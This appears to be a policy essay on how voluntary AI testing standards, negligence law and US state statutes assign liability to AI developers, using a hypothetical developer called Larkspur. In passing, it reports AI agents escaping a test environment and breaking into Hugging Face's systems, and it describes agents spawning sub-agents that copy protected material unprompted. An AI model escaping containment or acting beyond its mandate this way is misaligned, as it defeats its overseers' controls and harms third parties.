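In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh call for a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, assign them to AI companies and collect fees from those companies. At present Larkspur can hire an auditor it likes, and the auditor knows it may lose the next contract if its report is harsh. Under the proposal, Larkspur would pay the clearinghouse and have no say in which auditor it got.

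Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors partly because they expect recent Supreme Court decisions to make federal agencies less independent of politics. But their clearinghouse would also be a federal body, so a president might be able to influence which auditors it accredits. The fees would also be optional, so a company that expected a bad audit could stay out unless its customers, insurers or the law gave it a reason to join.

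## How a voluntary standard can define negligence

A company that avoids all audits may still have to explain its testing after someone is hurt. In the United States, this usually happens in a negligence suit, in which an injured person asks a court to make a careless person or company pay damages. Negligence is mostly state law that judges have developed case by case, so an injured person can sue without an AI statute.

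Suppose a criminal uses Larkspur's chatbot to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient is badly injured because the surgeons can't see her scans. She sues Larkspur. As Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, explains, she has to show that each of these is more likely than not:

- **Duty:** Larkspur owed her reasonable care.
- **Breach:** it took less care than a reasonable developer would have.
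- **Causation:** she would not have been injured if Larkspur had taken that care, and her injury was not too remote or unforeseeable a result.
- **Damage:** she suffered a kind of harm that courts compensate. Physical injury is the clearest kind.

Carelessness alone is not enough. If Larkspur skips every test and nobody gets hurt, there is nothing to sue over.

A standard matters mainly for breach. The jurors have to decide what a reasonable developer would have done, and most of them have never tested an AI model. The patient's lawyer can show them NIST's draft on misuse, AI 800-1, and ask why Larkspur never had a red team attack its safeguards. Larkspur can't answer that it was new to the business, because courts expect the same care from everyone doing the same activity. Choi points out that courts hold newly licensed teenagers and professional racing drivers to the same standard of care.

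Courts have long let juries see voluntary guidance. In *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc cites a 2000 case about a child hurt on school playground equipment, in which a South Carolina court ruled that industry standards are often highly relevant to the standard of care. In a 2012 case against a cruise line, a federal court in Florida said that advisory guidelines, "while not conclusive, are admissible as bearing on the standard of care".

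### Why common practice is not the last word

Larkspur might reply that its competitors don't run the test either. The best-known answer to that defence is *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), a decision by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. A radio forecast had warned of strong winds, and the tugs could have taken shelter, but neither had a working radio. Only one tug company on that coast supplied its boats with radios.

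Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable anyway. Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper* quotes his opinion that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" and that "courts must in the end say what is required". A reliable radio cost little and offered a lot of protection.

The decision is narrower than these lines suggest. Hand found that the tug companies had no settled custom, since some boats had radios and others didn't, and concluded that the companies without them were too slack. He didn't need to decide whether those companies would have been negligent if no boats had carried radios. The patient's lawyer would therefore have a stronger case if two or three of Larkspur's competitors already ran the test than if NIST had merely recommended it.

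A court may treat breaking a safety law, such as a speed limit, as a breach of duty without asking what a reasonable person would have done. Lawyers call this negligence per se. Departing from NIST's guidance can't have this effect by itself, because the guidance isn't law. Choi thinks well-designed federal AI standards might eventually support negligence per se claims, but a legislature or regulator would probably have to make the standards binding first.

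Even a binding law may not be enough. In the North Carolina Business Court's *Dougherty v. Bojangles Rests., Inc* (2026), former employees of a fast-food chain sued after hackers broke into its computers. They first claimed negligence per se under the Federal Trade Commission Act and HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, but later abandoned the claim. The court dismissed it, noting an earlier ruling that neither statute is a public safety law. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland also dismissed a negligence per se claim against Accenture, which provided computer support to the hotel company Starwood, but let the other tort claims continue. (A tort is a wrong, such as negligence, for which the victim can sue.)

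Following a standard doesn't guarantee that a company will win a negligence case, either. Choi calls compliance persuasive evidence of reasonable care, "though not automatic proof". The standard may be out of date, or the company may know about a danger that the standard's writers didn't. Fryc notes that following industry standards usually helps companies avoid punitive damages (extra damages meant to punish), but cites a case in which a company met the standards and still failed to warn customers about a risk it knew of. If Larkspur follows all of AI 800-1 but launches without fixing a universal jailbreak that its red team found a week earlier, its compliance won't help much.

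Courts do let custom determine what counts as reasonable care in some professions. A doctor who follows an established school of medicine has usually taken enough care, even if other doctors strongly disagree with that school. Choi argues that this rule may suit AI developers better, because their methods change quickly and experts disagree about which are reasonable. Courts could still punish obviously unacceptable practices. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, while medicine has many thousands of practitioners. If those companies all skipped an expensive test, skipping it could become the custom.

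### The Hand formula

In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Hand returned to the question of how much care is enough. In January 1944, a group of barges broke loose in New York Harbor, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in one of them, the *Anna C*. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had left 21 hours earlier, so nobody noticed the leak and the barge sank. Hand decided that its owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, so it had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

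Hand explained the owner's duty with a formula. A person is negligent who fails to take a precaution when:

*B* < *PL*

Here *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the accident without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. This version assumes that the precaution would prevent the accident entirely. If it would prevent only some of these accidents, *B* is compared with the expected loss the precaution would avoid.

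Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that criminals will use Larkspur's next model for a major cyberattack, and that such an attack would cost $5 billion. The expected cost is $5 million. A red-team test, with the repairs that follow from it, would prevent half of such attacks, so it is worth $2.5 million. If it costs $2 million, skipping it looks negligent. Small changes in the assumptions can reverse that result:

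| Chance of an attack | Share the test would prevent | What the test is worth | Skipping a $2 million test looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Half | $2.5 million | Negligent |
| 0.05% | Half | $1.25 million | Reasonable |
| 0.1% | A third | $1.7 million | Reasonable |

If the test prevents half of attacks, the dividing line is a probability of 0.08%. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented attack that precisely. The patient's expert might honestly estimate 0.2%, and Larkspur's might honestly estimate 0.02%.

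The two sides would also argue about the burden. If the test delays the launch by a week and Larkspur loses $3 million in sales, the company will say the real cost is $5 million. The patient's lawyer may answer that most of those customers would have bought the product a week later.

Hand offered his formula tentatively, and jurors normally consider what a reasonable person would do rather than apply the formula. It still helps identify which facts the two sides will dispute.

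### What a published test method changes

A published method can make a precaution cheaper. Suppose $1.5 million of the test's $2 million cost is for inventing it. If NIST publishes a suitable method, Larkspur only has to spend $500,000 to run the test. The chance of an attack above which the test is worth its cost then falls from 0.08% to 0.02%, so a 0.05% chance is now enough to justify it.

A cheap test can also change the estimate of the danger. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that Larkspur's model is very good at hacking. If it is, the chance of a major attack is 0.41%, and if it isn't, the chance is 0.01%. Before any testing, the overall chance is 0.05%, so the $2 million red-team test doesn't seem worth the money. Larkspur then runs a published benchmark, which we assume for simplicity is never wrong. If the benchmark shows that the model is very good at hacking, the red-team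 test is worth about $10 million, and skipping it is hard to defend. If it isn't, the red-team test is worth only $250,000.

Publication also weakens the excuse that nobody knew how to check. Choi expects courts to assume that developers know the commonly used techniques, but not the latest research. A NIST method would probably fall between the two, depending on how many developers had adopted it. Larkspur's lawyers would certainly point out that AI 800-1 is still a draft.

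Without an accepted testing method, a developer may prefer not to test, because an injured person's lawyer could demand any alarming results. Once a court accepts that a reasonable developer would have run a particular test, failing to run it becomes evidence of carelessness.

### The precedent in data security

Companies that store personal data have faced these arguments for longer than AI developers. *Dittman v. UPMC*, a Pennsylvania Supreme Court case, arose after thieves stole the personal and financial records of all 62,000 current and former employees of UPMC, a Pittsburgh hospital group. The employees sued in 2014, claiming among other things that the thieves had used the data to file false tax returns and that UPMC had fallen short of industry standards for encryption, firewalls and checking users' identities.

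The trial court dismissed the negligence claim, saying there were no generally accepted standards of care for protecting data and that allowing such claims could lead to hundreds of thousands of lawsuits. An appeals court agreed and added that security measures could never prevent every theft. AI developers could make similar arguments today, since experts disagree about how to test models and red teams keep finding jailbreaks.

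In November 2018, the state's supreme court revived the suit. It held that an employer that keeps sensitive data on an internet-connected computer must take reasonable care to protect it. The court also let the employees claim purely financial losses, which negligence law often excludes. Fenwick's *Pennsylvania High Court’s Dittman Ruling Makes It Harder To Dismiss Data Breach* quotes the court's reasoning that UPMC had to guard against a risk "arising out of that act" of collecting and storing the data. UPMC owed this duty even though criminals stole the records.

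The injured patient could similarly argue that Larkspur created a risk by releasing a model that is good at hacking. Her position is weaker in one respect, because UPMC required its employees to hand over their data, whereas she may never have heard of Larkspur. A California case is closer to hers. In October 2024, a federal court let consumers sue Accellion over alleged flaws in its file-transfer software, finding it plausible that the company owed them a duty of care, according to Inside Class Actions' *California federal court finds plaintiffs plausibly alleged that cloud solution company owed* (2024).

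Courts elsewhere may not follow Pennsylvania. Ropes & Gray (2019) described *Dittman* as the first decision by a state supreme court to formally recognise the duty. The Washington Legal Foundation (2019) noted that appeals courts in other states had reasoned the other way. In 2010, for example, an Illinois court refused to create a new duty to protect data after a mailing disclosed the details of more than 1,700 former Chicago school employees.

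Lawyers now regularly cite standards in these cases. Orrick's *District Court partially denies company’s motion to dismiss in data breach class* (2021) reports on a 2021 ruling in a ransomware case, where the plaintiffs accused a software company of failing to meet industry and regulatory standards. Tschider's *Locking Down Reasonable Cybersecurity Duty* treats industry standards as one source of a company's duty, alongside court decisions and federal and state law.

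The *Bojangles* employees alleged that the company had failed to implement version 2.0 of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide to managing the risk of cyberattack. NIST published that version on 26 February 2024, a week after the break-in began, so Bojangles could hardly have followed it in time, although earlier versions contained much of the same guidance. Anyone who relies on a standard in court has to check that it existed when the company made its choices.

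All these rulings came before trial, when judges ask only whether the allegations would support a claim if true. They show that a company can owe a duty to protect people from criminals, and that lawyers consider NIST's framework worth citing. No court in these cases found a company careless for departing from the framework.

### Whether courts already use the AI framework

Fryc goes further and claims that courts "are already using" NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to define the standard of care. The rulings Fryc cites don't support this. All but one came before NIST published the framework in January 2023, and they concern older products and activities.

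The exception is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case over the suicide of a teenager who had used the company's chatbots. Fryc cites a 2025 ruling in the case as an example of people suing over a chatbot as a defective product, not as an example of anyone using NIST's framework.

Courts have admitted voluntary guidelines on many other subjects as evidence, so they would probably admit the AI framework too. Public rulings on how much weight it deserves may come slowly, because most tort cases are dismissed or settled before trial.

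In a product defect claim over a chatbot, the question is whether the chatbot was unreasonably dangerous or lacked proper warnings, rather than whether the developer was careless. According to Fryc, most American courts also consider industry standards in these cases, but a minority don't. In a state where courts don't, Larkspur might be able to show a jury that it followed NIST's advice when defending against a negligence claim, but not when defending against a defect claim.

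### A suit over rushed testing

Testing before release is already an issue in litigation. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT. They claimed negligence and defective design, and alleged that OpenAI had compressed months of planned safety testing of its GPT-4o model into a week to launch it before a competing Google product. OpenAI denied responsibility for the death.

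This allegation fits the Hand formula well. If a company had already planned the tests, it must have thought them worth doing, and the extra burden of finishing them was mostly delay. The family would still have to show that longer testing would have uncovered the danger and led OpenAI to change the product. For that, they would need a test that showed how the model behaved over long conversations with a distressed teenager, and a test of whether it helps with weapons would not help them.

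OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, about ten weeks before NIST published the final Generative AI Profile. NIST's general framework from 2023 already existed, but it has much less detail on chatbots. The Profile would be more relevant to OpenAI's later decision to keep offering the model than to its release.

### The claim that standards already have legal force

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force" through negligence law. Starting from *The T. J. Hooper*, it reasons that courts look for reasonable practice, even where that differs from common practice. NIST consulted widely and has a reputation for fairness, so its recommendations are probably reasonable. Leading developers have also warned publicly of catastrophic risks and, in commitments to the White House in 2023, endorsed work on shared standards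 such as NIST's. They would therefore find it awkward to tell a jury that the risks were unforeseeable or that NIST's advice was unusual.

Kierans and colleagues then apply this to the Generative AI Profile's recommendation that developers have a plan to halt development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. Many leading developers didn't appear to have such a plan, so Kierans and colleagues conclude that many may already be breaching a duty of care.

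The first part of the argument is sound, and a company's own promises could be especially damaging evidence, but the conclusion goes too far. The halting plan is one of more than 200 suggested actions, and NIST lets companies choose the ones that suit them. Kierans and colleagues cite no ruling that applies the framework, and they concede that voluntary standards are "not automatically binding". Even if a jury agreed that every developer needs a halting plan, an injured person would still have to show that having one would have prevented the injury.

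"Legal force" is therefore too strong a term for NIST's advice. A company can ignore the advice today without breaking any law, but it risks a jury later holding this against it.

### Ball's case against tort liability

The policy researcher Dean Ball thinks courts are the wrong place to set standards for frontier developers. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he objects mainly to liability for misuse by customers. He accepts that tort law already applies to developers for at least some harms, and that it suits many accidents involving AI. He says a developer should probably be liable if its model escaped from a test and began defrauding people. Something similar happened in 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

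Ball compares the misuse of AI to the misuse of electricity and the telephone network. Someone defrauded over the phone can't sue the phone company. These technologies support so much of life that holding their suppliers liable for every misuse would make them liable for the harms of civilisation. Ball imagines a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water gives human intelligence and starts selling it. If the seller were liable for everything the drinkers later did, nobody would stay in the business. Almost any use of intelligence is foreseeable in some sense, so he doubts that foreseeability would limit a developer's liability much.

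The comparison leaves out what AI developers can do about misuse. A phone company can't tell a fraudulent call from an honest one without listening in, but Larkspur already runs filters that scan users' requests and block some of them. The spring's owner can't change the water to prevent its use in a murder. Under negligence law, Larkspur would pay only for harm it could have prevented with reasonable precautions. Ball's fable is a better argument against strict liability, under which a company pays however careful it was. As Ball himself says, many of the industries that have this protection are among the most heavily regulated in the country, whereas frontier developers face few federal rules.

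Ball expects negligence to become harsher in practice than it is in theory, particularly for open models. A jury could always conclude that keeping the model closed would have been safer, so Ball thinks developers of open models would in effect face strict liability. Developers could partly answer this with the Hand formula, because the burden of keeping a model closed includes the benefits that researchers and small companies would lose. But jurors would have an injured person in front of them and might give little weight to those scattered benefits.

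Ball also doubts that courts would hold the right company liable or set the right rule. Injured people have reason to sue whoever has the most money, even if a smaller company was more at fault. Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese start-up, ran on models made by Alibaba and Anthropic, and Ball expects that an American victim would have sued Anthropic. Judges and juries with no expertise in AI would write the first substantive standards, in whatever order accidents happened. One bad ruling could set back the American industry while it competes with China. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people, because by Ball's estimate victims receive only about half of the money awarded.

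A good technical standard would help jurors who lack expertise. If they can read what NIST recommended and why, they have less need to invent a rule themselves. Ball would instead let developers opt in to oversight by private regulators in return for protection from misuse claims.

### Vague text

A standard helps a jury only if it is specific enough to show when someone has failed to meet it. Choi complains that NIST's AI framework lists broad goals such as safety, fairness and privacy but leaves the choice of measurements and thresholds to "human judgment". If the patient's lawyer says Larkspur failed to measure risk adequately, Larkspur can produce its measurements and say it used its judgment.

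The examples of records in AI 800-1 are more useful to her lawyer. If Larkspur has none of these records, the jury can recognize the omission without understanding the technology. But if Larkspur hired a red team for only two days and set a lenient threshold, AI 800-1 contains no minimum that the company clearly failed to meet.

### Proof of causation

The patient may have more trouble proving causation than breach. Suppose the red-team test would have prevented 45% of major attacks. If there was a 0.1% chance of an attack causing $5 billion in harm, the test would have prevented $2.25 million in expected harm, so skipping it to save $2 million looks negligent. But if she knows nothing more about the attack that injured her, she can show only a 45% chance that the test would have stopped it, and she needs more than 50%. Every victim would face the same problem, so Larkspur could negligently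 skip the test and never owe damages.

Her claim could still succeed if the criminal used a jailbreak that any competent red team would have tried, because the chance that testing would have caught it might then be close to 100%. She would need Larkspur's logs to find out whether that happened.

Larkspur could also argue that the criminal would have used another model anyway. UK AISI's finding that open models are only months behind closed ones at hacking would support this. The argument is stronger for developers of ordinary models than for a developer that has just released the most capable one.

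NIST's guidance would help the patient show that the attack was foreseeable. This matters because courts sometimes decide that a careless company isn't liable for an injury when a criminal's act intervened. AI 800-1 is entirely about misuse and has an appendix on cyberattacks, so Larkspur could hardly claim that nobody foresaw this kind of attack.

AI agents make causation harder to trace. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) describe a user who asks an agent for a market report. The agent creates other agents, which copy protected material on a huge scale. Nobody told them to, and the user and developer may not have foreseen it. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts examine how the system worked and treat its safety features as evidence of how carefully people built it.

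Choi is less worried about unpredictable models. He argues that a developer that releases a volatile system without proper controls is probably still responsible if it should have foreseen the general kind of harm. Larkspur could be responsible if it should have foreseen that an agent with hacking skills and internet access might break into something, even if it couldn't have predicted the exact commands the agent would run.

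### Thresholds that no jury can see

Some of the most relevant evidence may be secret, because the NSA's benchmark and threshold for hacking ability are classified. If the NSA found Larkspur's model dangerous, the patient might never learn of it. If the NSA found the model harmless, Larkspur might not know the result or might be unable to tell the jury.

A judge can't simply order the government to reveal such information. Under *United States v. Reynolds*, a 1953 Supreme Court case, the government can keep military and state secrets out of civil trials, even when the injured person needs them. If it did so, both sides would have to rely on NIST's public guidance and the developer's test records, which a court can usually order the company to produce.

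## American statutes that reward or require following a standard

Several American states have tried to set how much legal weight a voluntary standard carries before anyone is hurt, instead of leaving that to a jury afterwards. Depending on the state, a company that follows a recognised standard may earn a defence against state penalties, or it may have to publish how it deals with standards. Injured people can't sue under any of these laws, but the defences work only against the state, so the hospital patient from the negligence example could still bring her claim against Larkspur.

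### Texas: a defence for companies that find their own violations

Texas's AI law took effect on 1 January 2026. It bans a short list of practices, most of them only when they are intentional. For example, nobody may develop a system with the intent of encouraging suicide or crime. The state's attorney general enforces the law and must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. Fines run from $80,000 to $200,000 for a violation that can't be fixed.

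Under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a company is not liable if it "discovers a violation" through feedback, through testing (including red-team testing), by following state agencies' guidelines, or through an internal review. The internal review counts only if the company substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework.

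Lawyers disagree about what this means. The law firm Greenberg Traurig lists substantial compliance with NIST's framework as a defence in its own right. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* treats it as a condition on one way of discovering a violation. The text supports the narrower reading, because the words about NIST qualify only "an internal review process". If that is right, a company gets no defence from following NIST when the attorney general finds the violation first. A company whose red team finds the violation doesn't need to follow any framework.

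Following NIST's guidance could still help a company in an investigation. After a complaint, the attorney general can demand the company's performance metrics, the known limitations of its system and a description of its safeguards. A company that keeps the records NIST suggests will have most of this on file.

### Colorado: a duty and a defence, both repealed

Colorado's 2024 act covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. The businesses using the systems also had to run a risk-management programme in line with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or something similar, as Fryc explains.

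The act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), also offered companies a defence. To use it, a company had to prove that it had discovered and cured the violation through user feedback, red-teaming or an internal review. It also had to prove that it complied with both the latest version of NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, with an equivalent framework, or with one that the attorney general had designated.

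Texas's defence is easier to obtain because the company only has to discover the violation. Read literally, the defence would protect a company that found a violation and did nothing, although a court might be reluctant to read it that way.

Colorado's act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the original was due to start, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) contains no duty of care, no reference to NIST or ISO and no defence for following a framework. From 1 January 2027, developers of automated decision tools must tell the businesses that use them about intended uses, training data and known limitations. Those businesses must notify the people affected and, within 30 days of an adverse decision, explain what part the tool played. People can then ask for corrections to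 their data and, where commercially reasonable, for a human to reconsider the decision.

Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) argues that losing the defence matters less because companies have less need of one when their obligations are clear. It is easier to tell whether a bank sent a notice than whether it took reasonable care. But the new law adds nothing to the reasons other laws already give companies to test for discrimination.

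### California and New York: published protocols

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Most of its requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they manage catastrophic risks.

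Under California's SB 53, a developer's framework must describe how the developer "approaches" incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" (AGORA's unofficial copy of the act, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The California Governor's Office (2025) summarised this as describing how the company "has incorporated" them, but under the act's own wording, a developer could arguably comply by explaining why it follows none.

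The act treats testing similarly. A large developer must describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, how it assesses whether a model has them, and how it uses outside assessors. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, including how far outside assessors were involved. The act doesn't require a red-team test or any particular score. A developer can redact trade secrets and security details if it describes and justifies the redactions as far as it safely can.

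Only California's attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. Violations include a company misleading the public about its framework or failing to comply with it. A company that promises in its framework to follow a voluntary standard is therefore legally bound to follow it.

The act can also make federal guidance on incident reporting binding. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The office may designate a federal law or guidance document with equivalent reporting rules, and a developer may choose to follow that instead. A developer that chooses the federal guidance and then fails to meet it violates California law.

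The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* similarly requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" the same subjects, including standards and outside assessment. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

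New York splits enforcement between two bodies, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services collects incident reports, charges large developers for its running costs and can fine those that fail to file a disclosure statement. The office can also write rules and consider new reporting requirements, so it might ask for more information about red-teaming than the act does.

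### One developer under five laws

Suppose Larkspur has followed NIST's framework and the Generative AI Profile but skipped the red-team test. Larkspur is large enough for the frontier laws to apply, and a bank screens loan applications with a version of its chatbot sold for that purpose.

| Law | What following NIST earns | What skipping the test costs |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | A defence if Larkspur's own review finds a violation | One way of finding violations, but no fine |
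| Colorado, 2024 (never in force) | Part of a defence, which also needed ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent framework | One way of finding violations |
| Colorado, 2026 | Nothing | Nothing |
| California | Something to describe in its published framework | Up to $1 million if that framework promised the test |
| New York, from 2027 | Something to describe, in more detail | Up to $1 million if promised, and $3 million for later violations |

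None of these laws punishes Larkspur simply for skipping the test. In California and New York, whether it faces a penalty depends on what it promised, which gives its lawyers a reason to promise little. Larkspur risks a penalty if it wrote "We red-team every model for at least 200 hours before release," but faces little risk if it wrote "we use a range of assessment methods as appropriate." New York's "in detail" requirement gives the attorney general better grounds to object to the vaguer wording.

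Larkspur might still save money by breaking its promise to run the test. If the test would have cost $2 million, skipping it saves more than California's maximum fine for one violation. Larkspur would probably pay more in the end, though, because a misleading statement about the test would be another violation. The hospital patient could also use the broken promise as strong evidence in her negligence suit.

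Colorado's new law gives companies an incentive to test less. Larkspur has to tell the bank about the chatbot's known limitations, and a company that tests less will know of fewer limitations to disclose.

The patient's injury would probably not count as a critical safety incident in California or New York. Both states define catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and in her case a criminal was directing it. Texas wouldn't hold Larkspur responsible either, because its law excuses a company when someone else uses its system for a prohibited purpose.

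### Private certifiers

Under all these laws, the state has to judge a company's conduct after the fact. Ball proposes that private bodies judge it continuously instead. The government would authorise and oversee several of these bodies, and each could set its own technical standards. A developer could choose a body and show it that the developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's models could not sue the developer in tort. Civil rights and consumer protection law would still apply.

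Ball wants the certifiers to examine whole companies rather than individual models. Developers update their models almost weekly, and a threshold based on computing power soon covers models that are no longer at the frontier. A certifier could look at a company's research practices, its models' resistance to jailbreaks and whether it lets the government test them before release. The certifier could also change its requirements faster than a legislature could amend a statute.

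California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced a version of this idea in 2025 as Senate Bill 813. Under the first draft, the state's attorney general would license the private bodies, and certified developers would have a defence in lawsuits over injuries and property damage.

One objection is that developers would shop for a lenient certifier. Suppose Larkspur expects to pay $5 million in damages for misuse of its next model, and a $2 million red-team test would halve that. Without certification, running the test saves Larkspur $500,000, so it has a reason to do so. Now suppose two certifiers each charge $500,000 and offer full protection from these suits, but only one requires the test. Larkspur would pay $2.5 million with the strict certifier and $500,000 with the lenient one, so it chooses the lenient one and skips the test. The public is then less protected than it would be without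 the scheme.

Ball's proposal includes safeguards against such a "race to the bottom", but the government would need to be willing to use them, for instance by revoking a lenient certifier's licence and the legal protection of every company it had certified. Larkspur would then have some reason to avoid a certifier with a bad reputation. A body that assigned auditors to companies, like the clearinghouse that Garcia and Siegel Singh propose, would stop companies from shopping for auditors, but it would also end the competition between approaches that Ball wants.

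The other objection is that victims would go uncompensated. If Larkspur is certified, the patient can sue only the criminal, who may be abroad or penniless, or perhaps the hospital. When Congress limited lawsuits against vaccine makers in 1986, it created a fund to compensate people injured by vaccines, and a tax on each dose finances the fund. Certified AI developers could pay into a similar fund. Without one, victims would bear the losses from misuse that better safeguards might have prevented.

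### The federal position in December 2026

Congress could override these state laws, but a president can't do so by executive order. In December 2025, President Trump instead directed the federal government to challenge "onerous" state AI laws. The order named Colorado's 2024 act, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado, arguing that the act was unconstitutional, and the Justice Department joined the suit.

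After the repeal, xAI had 28 days to amend its complaint to cover the replacement law. In May 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* warned that the suit might delay the law's planned January start.

The March 2026 National Policy Framework for AI consists of recommendations to Congress and has no legal force. The Congressional Research Service quotes one recommendation, to "establish plans to mitigate potential concerns" in consultation with industry.

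Two members of the House of Representatives, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, made a more detailed proposal. On 4 June 2026 they released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act for comment, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The draft would override state AI laws for three years and write existing federal programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

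In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. These audits would also be a poor substitute for testing before release, because a developer can release several models between audits.

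On 23 July, Obernolte introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. The bill would require audits and transparency reports for frontier developers, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). The requirements would depend on a developer's size, and national standards would replace differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

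Two other bills would require testing before release. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, H.R. 6356, would require evaluations of certain systems before anyone uses them, but it addresses discrimination rather than weapons or hacking. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in September 2025 would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before release. Neither bill has become law, and both face the same January deadline.

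### Whether a safe harbour rewards paperwork

A safe harbour protects a company that has followed a named standard, but companies may produce compliance documents and change little else. Shook, Hardy & Bacon describe compliance under Colorado's old act as "papering defenses" through assessments and risk frameworks. Because NIST's guidance has no pass mark, it would be hard to show that Larkspur had not substantially complied, even if the company had only recorded that it accepted every risk.

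The worry is more serious for some laws. Colorado's old defence required a company to find a violation and fix it, which is more than paperwork. Texas's law also rewards finding violations, but it is weaker because it doesn't mention fixing them. If Greenberg Traurig's broader reading is right and following NIST's framework is enough by itself, Texas's law would deserve most of the criticism.

Fryc describes bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont that would give companies much more, by protecting developers from product liability suits. To qualify, a developer would have to test its system in line with industry best practice and send the attorney general its red-team results and the steps it took in response. This is a better condition than having a written policy, because an official could see whether the company had ignored a serious flaw that its red team found. But the bills let the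 industry decide what counts as best practice. Businesses that only use AI systems would qualify by adopting a risk-management framework.

Rewarding paperwork still has some benefits. A small company can't predict what a jury will consider reasonable, and a safe harbour gives it a list of things to do. The records can also help investigators later. These benefits justify a modest reward, such as a lower fine. Full protection from injured people's claims should depend on something outsiders can check, such as whether the company found serious flaws and fixed them before release.

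### Old editions and new ones

If a law cites a fixed edition of a standard, companies may have to follow advice that the standard's writers have since abandoned. If it cites the latest edition, as Texas's law does, those writers can change the law's effect without a vote in the legislature. Courts in some states have objected to legislatures handing over their power in this way, although the objection is weaker when following the standard is only a defence.

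NIST's current revision makes this a practical problem. If NIST extends the White House's cuts on diversity and misinformation to the Generative AI Profile, a company in Texas could ignore those subjects and still qualify for the defence, even though nobody had asked Texas legislators whether they wanted that.

Texas could also have the opposite problem of naming an outdated text, because its law refers to the Profile, which dates from July 2024, and not the general framework that NIST is replacing. If NIST moves the Profile's contents into a new document with "SI" in the title, lawyers could argue about whether that document is the "most recent version" of the Profile or a different work. If it is a different work, the law would still refer to the 2024 text. Most companies could probably avoid this argument because Texas also accepts "another" recognised framework.

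A company that follows a standard shouldn't lose its legal defence as soon as the standard is revised. A 2018 Ohio law gives companies a defence in data breach suits if they follow a recognised security framework, such as NIST's, and allows them a year to comply when the framework changes.

California and New York avoid the problem by referring to standards in general, but this makes a developer's obligations less clear. California's rule on incident reports is a better model. An official designates a particular federal document after checking that it is strict enough, and must withdraw the designation if it no longer is, so someone in the state government has to read each new edition.

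## Standards with binding force in Europe and China

California lets an official decide whether a federal document is strict enough to use under its AI law. Much of the European Union's AI Act works similarly. Legislators wrote general requirements, private standards bodies supply the technical detail, and the European Commission decides whether the resulting standards are good enough. China sets numerical pass marks directly in its chatbot standard, and a company has to report its results before it can launch a chatbot to the public.

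### From the AI Act to a European standard

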